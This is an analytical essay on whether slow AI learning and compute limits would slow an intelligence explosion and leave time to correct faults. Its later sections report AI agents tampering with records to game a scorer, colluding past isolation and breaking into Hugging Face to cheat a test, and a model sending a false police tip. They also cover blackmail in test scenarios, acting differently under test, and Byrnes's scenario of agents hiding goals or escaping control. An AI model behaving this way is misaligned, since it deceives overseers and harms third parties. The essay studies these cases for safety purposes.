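Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model, which gave a much longer delay. The model starts when AI has just fully automated AI research and software is improving about ten times as fast as it was in 2025. In one case, three software doublings are enough to double the pace of improvement. Without retraining, software quality in that case goes to infinity after about 5 months. With retraining, it takes about 16 months if the first training run lasted 100 days, or 10 months if it lasted 30. The infinities aren't realistic, but the comparison shows how much the length of the first run matters.

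The two methods differ because they assume different things about the period before AI takes over the research. In the calculation that gives six doublings, companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short and cause little delay by the time AI has fully automated the research. In the spreadsheet, software is already improving ten times as fast but the latest run still took 100 days, so new training takes a long time to make much difference. After 60 days, the effective amount of training has risen by only about 60 percent. Sharing chips probably also adds some of the extra time, because one version of the spreadsheet uses half the computing power for retraining and the other uses all of it for research.

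The longer delay is therefore more realistic if automation comes suddenly. AI has been taking over research tasks gradually, which favours the shorter delay. But there is little sign yet of the shorter training runs that this calculation assumes. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, still say that a run can take three months or more, although their source is from 2025.

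In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) later tested the smaller correction in a fuller model, running many simulations with different assumptions. They estimated a nearly 60 percent chance that AI would make at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and a nearly 20 percent chance that it would make at least ten years' worth. Adding retraining changed none of their estimates by more than two percentage points. One reason is that the correction works in both directions. In simulations where progress is slowing down, companies can let training runs last longer, so progress slows less sharply.

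These results depend on training runs getting shorter whenever necessary. The length of a run is roughly the number of calculations it requires divided by the number that the chips perform each second. A better algorithm reduces the calculations required, and using more chips increases the number performed each second, as long as the work can be divided among them. Companies can also skip the full run and keep improving a model they already have, as Cursor does every five hours. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows how far this can go.

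A more efficient algorithm doesn't shorten a clinical trial in the same way, because it won't make scar tissue build up any faster in the lungs of patients taking rentosertib. In the invented model, a clinical outcome is therefore more like d, while a training run is more like the part that shrinks.

### When there is nobody left to copy

Davidson has since considered another kind of delay. In his September 2026 essay for Forethought, he argues that good training data will be harder to get once AI is better than people, and that this will slow progress but not stop it from accelerating.

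So far, developers have improved their data largely by making better use of what people already know. They filter out bad web pages, pay experts to demonstrate their work, and turn human-written software into practice tasks. OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose. None of these methods can supply demonstrations better than the best human work. To go further, an AI has to create the data itself, for example by thinking about a problem for a long time and training on the answer.

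AI can create better training data, as AlphaProof's millions of proofs show. Davidson points out that setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. But creating better data takes a lot of computing power, and he expects progress to slow down when AI has to start doing this.

He calls a second problem the "paradigm tax". Current models understand the Transformer design because they have read about it in a huge number of blog posts, tutorials and programs. If an AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written about it yet. The AI could write a paper and add it to the next model's training data, but today's models need far more than one paper to understand an idea well. An AI might therefore match human researchers on the methods it learned from people but fall behind them on its own inventions.

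Until AI learns as efficiently as people do, it has to do extra work to master each new method. It could write thousands of varied examples to learn from, or find a way to learn from fewer. Once it learns as efficiently as people do, a good explanation of a new idea may be enough, and the extra work largely disappears.

Davidson expects acceleration to continue because these factors make every step harder by about the same proportion. In the invented model without a fixed wait, suppose each generation's research takes 50 percent longer. The generations then take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, for a total of 36 months instead of 24, but each still takes half as long as the one before. A fixed wait has a different effect because it doesn't shrink along with the research time.

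The argument works only if the handicap stays the same. If making better data became twice as hard with each generation, the extra difficulty would cancel out the faster research, and every generation would take 12 months. Nobody has measured how the difficulty changes well above human level. But Davidson notes that data in many fields is already close to the best that people can produce, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect may be small. The recent acceleration at Anthropic is weak evidence for his view, since it came when developers already relied heavily on expert data. Davidson would be surprised if the two effects together more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion.

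### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A company could soon have millions of AI researchers, but it can't get millions of extra chips as quickly, because chips take time to manufacture. Progress may keep accelerating on the chips the company already has if the researchers can get the same results from fewer or smaller experiments. But if every good idea needs a large experiment, most will go untested until chips are free.

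Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which is closer to the truth. They model the rate at which algorithms improve as:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power available for research, and L is research labour, which can come from people or AI. F combines K and L into total research effort. The exponent φ reflects whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, λ allows for wasted effort when many researchers work at once, and θ is a constant.

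Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows with A. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If σ is 2, a company whose researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power will use about 2 percent more computing power per researcher. When σ is above 1, labour can keep making up for a shortage of chips, and explosive growth is possible if φ + λ is more than 1. When σ is below 1, the shortage eventually limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are, and growth is explosive only if φ alone is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI.

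They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. With computing power as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which suggests that labour and chips can replace each other easily and that a shortage of chips needn't prevent an explosion.

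But the companies' models were also growing, so a useful experiment may have needed more computing power each year. In an alternative version, Whitfill and Wu therefore counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The price per experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies kept paying. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments, so a software intelligence explosion would stall.

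The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power most of the companies used for research, so they assumed these companies always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the estimate of −0.10, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. The more optimistic estimate is also uncertain, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

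Progress could still accelerate a lot if σ were slightly below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), another note by Davidson, calculates how fast software progress could become with unlimited AI researchers and a fixed supply of chips. The table converts his figures to σ and adds the case where σ is zero, assuming that labour and chips have equal weight in the formula.

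| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0 | No faster |
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | about 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Critics at the research group Epoch AI had used a value of about 0.7, from a study of American manufacturing. Davidson thinks AI research is more flexible than manufacturing. A washing-machine factory can't learn much by making a tiny washing machine, but AI researchers can learn from small models, stop bad experiments early, and choose better ones to begin with. The manufacturing figures also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. He thinks the true value is probably between 0.83 and 1, in which case a shortage of chips would matter only after progress had become much faster.

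He also argues that large experiments can't be essential, because AI companies can now run fewer of them and progress hasn't slowed. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power. His argument is a good reason to doubt that σ is zero. But total computing power also grew rapidly over that decade, and it wouldn't during a software intelligence explosion.

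Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but some methods that work well in small tests fail in large models. If AI gets better at predicting which small-scale results will hold up, researchers will be able to make more progress with the same chips.

### Is AI progress driving itself yet?

Whether fully automated research would accelerate also depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Researchers measure this with the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last, provided nothing else gets in the way, and if r is below 1, progress slows.

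Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. These estimates are uncertain, and for two of the areas the plausible range includes values well below 1. Using averages from the same study, they calculate that after full automation the first doubling of software would take 4.5 months, and each later one would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, by which time progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

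This calculation leaves out training time. Adding one extra doubling for retraining each time the pace doubles, as Davidson does, would extend the 17 months to about 23. If every doubling instead required a three-month wait that could not shrink, the total time per doubling would start at 7.5 months and could never fall below three, so progress could never become more than 2.5 times as fast. A company could partly avoid this limit by putting several improvements into each training run.

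Past estimates of r may also be too high for a world in which companies can use only the chips they already have. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some inventions become more valuable as training runs grow. In one set of experiments, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, when both used 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Companies moved to much larger runs over the years and got more out of the same invention, so part of the progress that looks like new ideas in the data came from additional computing power.

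Davidson accepts that this could be a serious obstacle. If software improved only half as fast without larger training runs, r would halve, which he writes "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. Halving the estimates that Chan and colleagues cite would put all three below 1. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2 already includes a deduction for fixed hardware, though they call their figures rough.

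The strength of this effect is unclear. The experiments with the Transformer used at most 10^18 calculations, and the researchers extrapolated from them to runs 100,000 times as large. Better data, which might not depend on larger runs, may also explain much of the progress. Anthropic's recent account of its own models suggests that a company can now make large gains without ever-larger training runs, but it doesn't show that the company could have made them without more computing power for experiments.

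A writer for Epoch AI's newsletter leans towards thinking that chips are a strong bottleneck, but still gives about a 15 percent chance that software could improve 100,000-fold in a year. Davidson, who is more worried about an explosion, put the chance of something very similar at 10 to 40 percent.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct check on whether AI progress has become self-sustaining. It estimates that progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers, computing power or other outside help if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the figure has been about 9 percent, but it has been rising.

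Both percentages are rough, and the 9 percent depends on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Still, the result is consistent with the acceleration at Anthropic, because getting more chips and hiring more people can also speed a company up. AI may already be speeding up progress without being able to sustain the acceleration on its own.

Cunningham and colleagues add that AI progress could start to accelerate in the narrow skills needed to improve AI's own algorithms without accelerating in everything else. Coding agents could then keep improving faster and faster while drug researchers still had to wait years for trials.

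## Would slower learning leave time to correct mistakes?

Where AI has to learn slowly, people may have longer to notice, understand and fix a fault in it. The time they need to do this is the correction time. Slow learning makes AI safer only if people can correct the fault before it does serious harm.

### Correcting a reward

Silver and Sutton accept that developers will sometimes give an agent the wrong reward, so they propose a reward that can change. A neural network would compute this reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the surroundings. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would also report how satisfied they are, and the network would use these reports to learn which combinations of measurements lead to satisfied users. A small number of reports could then steer an agent that learns from a huge number of measurements.

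Silver and Sutton's example comes from a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources making them. They suggest changing the reward at the first signs of human concern, long before that point. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise those goals when someone games the system. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

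Slow learning would help this scheme. Suppose a fitness assistant gives too much weight to steps, and after three weeks the user's knees start to hurt. By then, an assistant that updates weekly has had three rounds of learning how to get the user to walk more, while one that updates nightly has had 21 and may have become much more persuasive. The user complains on the same day in both cases, but the slower assistant has done less damage and has less to unlearn.

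### When the agent plans around its programmers

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on reinforcement-learning agents, thinks the scheme will eventually fail (*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, 2025). Developers now train an agent and watch what it does. If they don't like the result, they switch the agent off, change the reward or the training, and try again. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. Its developers could try rewarding it for passing markers along the course. Byrnes calls this cycle of training and correction the "usual agent debugging loop", and he expects it to keep working for quite a while.

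He argues that it will stop working once an agent is good enough at planning to treat its programmers as an obstacle. A person who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch. Similarly, an agent that expects its programmers to change it if they discover its goals can hide those goals, or copy itself to a computer they don't control. The programmers then see good behaviour and find nothing to fix, so giving them another year wouldn't help.

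Some acts also can't be undone. The agents Byrnes has in mind choose between plans using a learned estimate of how good each one is, and the reward corrects this estimate only after the agent has acted. A late correction is good enough if the agent steered a boat in circles, but not if its plan was to escape or to rewrite the reward. Slow learning offers little protection here, since an agent might take years to acquire a skill and a few minutes to do something irreversible with it.

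Byrnes doesn't think adjustable rewards solve the problem. An agent rewarded for recorded steps could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, and a very powerful one could force the user to exercise. If the reward depends on the user's satisfaction, the agent could force the user to report being satisfied. He argues that choosing flexibly among a hundred measurements doesn't help if every combination rewards something dangerous. His argument is convincing for an agent that can overpower its user, but much less so for an app that can only send messages and that the user can delete. So the disagreement is largely about how long agents will stay weak enough to correct.

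### Do current agents fit Byrnes's argument?

Byrnes's argument assumes that agents learn a model of the world, plan with it, and get their goals from reinforcement learning. He doesn't apply it to the language models of 2025, which he thought were mostly decent because they had learned to imitate people. Silver and Sutton want agents that rely much less on human data, so the assumption fits their proposal better than it fits current products. But Byrnes also saw signs that reinforcement learning was making language models more ruthless, and developers have used much more of it since.

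The evidence from language models is mixed. Anthropic studied several incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises. It found that Claude never tried to conceal its actions and sometimes tried to stop the task. Some of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, tampered with records of their own actions in July 2026. The tampering was meant to fool an automatic scorer, and there is no sign that it was also meant to prevent retraining, so it falls well short of what Byrnes fears. But it shows that current agents sometimes hide evidence that they expect to be checked.

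Developers can still fix particular faults. Anthropic found that leading models would resort to blackmail in some invented scenarios, and has since reported substantial progress in preventing this. But in follow-up research, Anthropic describes four more kinds of failure in newer models, including altering records and hiding a change to code. Byrnes worries that developers will train away each warning sign, count that as success, and then build more capable agents with the same underlying problem.

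A reader commenting on Byrnes's essay argues, more hopefully, that reward hacking also makes AI less useful, because an AI that learns to write papers that merely look good won't do good research. Companies may therefore have to solve much of the problem before they can build very capable agents. Byrnes replies that the owner could withhold the reward until the work has clearly succeeded. If the job is to make money, for example, the owner could wait until the money is in the bank and has passed some checks. This would produce a profitable agent that still didn't care about anyone, and it would work until the agent could seize control of its reward. He doesn't think waiting would work for safety research, because a bad argument can convince even the experts.

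Another reader points out that the timing of debugging's failure matters most. If debugging keeps working until AI can do much of the safety research, people might find a better method before they need it. That seems too uncertain to rely on, but slow learning could lengthen the period in which faults are still visible. People would have to use that time well, and they have a poor record of doing so.

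### The false tip and the break-in

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the model's job was to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October (the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

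It was luck that the tip did little harm. The website's records listed it as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to the police. Sending the form took moments, but the correction came almost three months later, when Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

The break-in at Hugging Face that month was far more serious. OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking problems, some of which turned out to be impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They got into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected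 it to the break-in the next day, and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and agents going online without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI took the affected service offline only when it failed on 4 July, then resumed testing three days later. The attack on Hugging Face began within the week.

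OpenAI had roughly six weeks between the first signs and the break-in, including a short pause, but didn't find the underlying problem. Its training had sometimes made the problem worse. OpenAI found that agents had received rewards after getting round restrictions, in one case for copying the answer to a task. A slower learner might have picked up fewer bad habits in those six weeks, but someone would still have had to take the warnings seriously.

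*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls the break-in a major warning shot that might be the last. If Byrnes is right that more capable agents will hide their intentions better, extra time to correct mistakes is more useful now than it will be later.

### Comparing the timescales

The table compares some documented learning times with correction times. The cases differ a lot, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

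| Case | What took the time | How long |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning and release** | | |
| Cursor's Composer | One round of learning from users | About 5 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Release of GPT-5 to release of GPT-5.1, in 2025 | About 3 months |
| Rentosertib | Treatment of one patient in the Phase 3 trial | 52 weeks |
| **Correction** | | |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Start of release to reversal | Within 5 days |
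| Hugging Face break-in | Start of the break-in to OpenAI linking it to its agents | 9 days |
| Hugging Face break-in | End of the break-in to the published investigations | About 6 weeks |
| Haiku 4.5's false tip | Tip to the police learning of it | 81 days |
| An Anthropic security incident | Incident in January 2026 to discovery in August | About 7 months |
| European Union's AI Act | Proposal to entry into force | More than 3 years |

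At one update every five hours, a developer could release more than 40 versions in the nine days that OpenAI took to trace the break-in, and almost 400 in the 81 days before the police heard about the tip. A drug trial's treatment period, by contrast, is long enough to find and investigate most of the faults in the table, so the claim that slower learning leaves time to correct mistakes is much more plausible there.

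Corrections are fastest when users can see the fault. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic accused of ‘secret sabotage’ as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities*, reports that users objected to hidden restrictions on AI development work in a model Anthropic had released the day before. Anthropic apologised and decided to make the restrictions visible. But no user could have complained about the January incident in the table. Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company eventually widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

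Finding out why a fault happened takes longer than noticing it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months. For METR's own, narrower study of the break-in, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files to study, along with about 1,300 very long transcripts, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Better AI could shorten investigations as well as research, but people would need good reasons to trust its findings.

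New laws take even longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and lawmakers then had to add rules for general-purpose models. Officials can respond faster under existing laws. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about five weeks after the company disclosed the break-in.

### Evidence about safety is slow too

A long feedback delay holds up learning, but it can also hold up the discovery of faults. Suppose an agent finishes one round of learning each time results arrive, after a delay of d. A fault shows up in the same results, and people then need a further time f to understand and fix it. By the time they have finished, the agent has gone through about this many rounds:

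rounds before correction = (d + f) / d = 1 + f/d

If the fix takes four weeks, an agent with a five-hour delay has gone through about 135 rounds by then, while one with a year's delay has gone through barely more than one. Slower learning therefore gives people an advantage, because the agent goes through fewer rounds while they understand and fix a fault.

A longer delay before feedback reduces the number of mistakes an AI can build on top of each other, but never below one, and it makes each mistake last longer. An AI tutor that learns only from exam results will teach for a year before anyone sees that its new method is bad. Its developers can change the method in four weeks, but they have to wait for the next summer's exams to find out whether the change worked.

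The advantage can disappear when an agent learns from one signal but the harm it does shows up later in another. The tutor, for example, learned from 200 nights of ratings before any exam results arrived. In such cases, real-world time would delay the correction without slowing the learning.

Developers would like to avoid the wait by testing agents in artificial situations before release. This doesn't always work, because a model may behave differently when it identifies a situation as a test. Some evidence about safety, like some evidence about skill, therefore has to come from real use. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results for Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model's output often described the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent how it would behave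 in a real emergency.

### Slow to learn, quick to copy

A skill that took years to learn can be in use everywhere the next day. Suppose the robot surgeon from earlier performs 1,000 operations a year during its five years of training, and has a fault that harms one patient in 10,000. There is about a 60 percent chance that the fault never appears in those 5,000 operations. The company then copies the skill to 10,000 robots, which perform four operations each on their first day. The fault will harm about four patients in those 40,000 operations.

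Five years of slow learning would have given the developers plenty of time to find common faults but too few operations to find this one. More robots would have revealed it sooner, but would also have sped up the learning.

Agents that can communicate can spread a discovery without retraining. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how one of OpenAI's agents found a way to obtain files from the company. Within hours, hundreds of other agents were using it. OpenAI's staff would have had to notice and respond within those hours to stop it from spreading.

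### Agents that change after their tests

The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic's safety assessment of the model, came out nine months before the false tip. It included how the model behaves when it works on its own. Haiku 4.5 doesn't keep learning after its release, so Anthropic had tested the same model that later sent the tip, but the tests didn't prevent the mistake.

An agent that learned throughout those nine months would be harder to vouch for. With an update every five hours, it would have changed more than 1,300 times since its assessment. Developers can run automatic tests on each new version, as Cursor does, but these find only faults that somebody thought to test for. By the end of a six-week investigation, the agent would have been updated about 200 times since the version being investigated.

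The personal assistants that Silver and Sutton describe would make this harder still, because each would learn from its own user for years. A company with a million users might have a million different agents. One could have learned to nag, another to flatter and a third to hide bad news, and tests on the original model wouldn't detect these habits. The company could have all the assistants share one set of weights, which would make testing easier but also spread any fault to every user.

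Slow learning helps, because if an agent changes only a little in a year, last year's tests remain a fairly good guide to its behaviour. But one long-awaited result could change that behaviour a lot, which would make the tests less reliable.

### Turning a delay into time for checking

Drug trials, Silver and Sutton's example of a brake, are relatively safe because people designed them to be. A company tries a new drug on a few people before it runs a large trial. Independent experts can examine the results partway through and stop the trial if it is harming patients, and a regulator must approve the drug before the company can sell it. How long the treatment takes depends on patients' bodies, but people chose to use that time to look for side effects.

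AI developers could do the same with staged deployment, which means releasing a system to a few users first. If the surgeon's maker started with 100 robots, they would perform 400 operations a day, and the fault would harm one patient about every 25 days. If the company then kept the robots running for the 30 working days it needed to find the cause, they would harm about one more patient, compared with about 120 for a fleet of 10,000. The company could also stop all the robots at the first injury, which is much easier when hospitals don't yet depend on them.

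Developers could also limit how often an agent updates. The tutor's developers could collect ratings every night but change the tutor only after seeing exam results. That would cut 200 rounds of learning to one, which is a large loss if the tutor is already good. They would lose less learning if they kept updating the tutor for most students while a smaller group used an older version. If the newer tutor's students did worse in the exam, the developers would know that the updates had done harm, and they would have a working version to go back to.

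Physical experiments give people time to review one round while they wait for the next. In the protein laboratory that GPT-5 directed, most mixtures had to incubate for 20 hours, and a scientist could use that time to check the model's reasoning without delaying the work. In software, an hour of review may stop the agent from learning for an hour, so a company in a hurry has more reason to skip it. Even in the laboratory, someone has to assign a scientist to do the review. The company could just as easily have the model plan the next batch overnight and the robots start it in the morning, without any review.

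Deliberate pauses gave OpenAI and Anthropic time to make changes, but the pauses began only after agents had attacked real systems. OpenAI paused some of its work on models after the break-in and delayed the release of Astra while it reviewed its safety practices. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it resumed its external security evaluations only once it had new practices in place.

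Slowing down before an accident is harder, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI developers that progress may soon need to slow, but that no single company can risk going first. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the signatories included senior executives, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

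MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that the statement urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The statement didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Automated AI research takes place mostly in software, where physical experience imposes few delays. If people want time to check that research, they will have to agree on how much, and have a way to tell whether everyone is keeping to the agreement.
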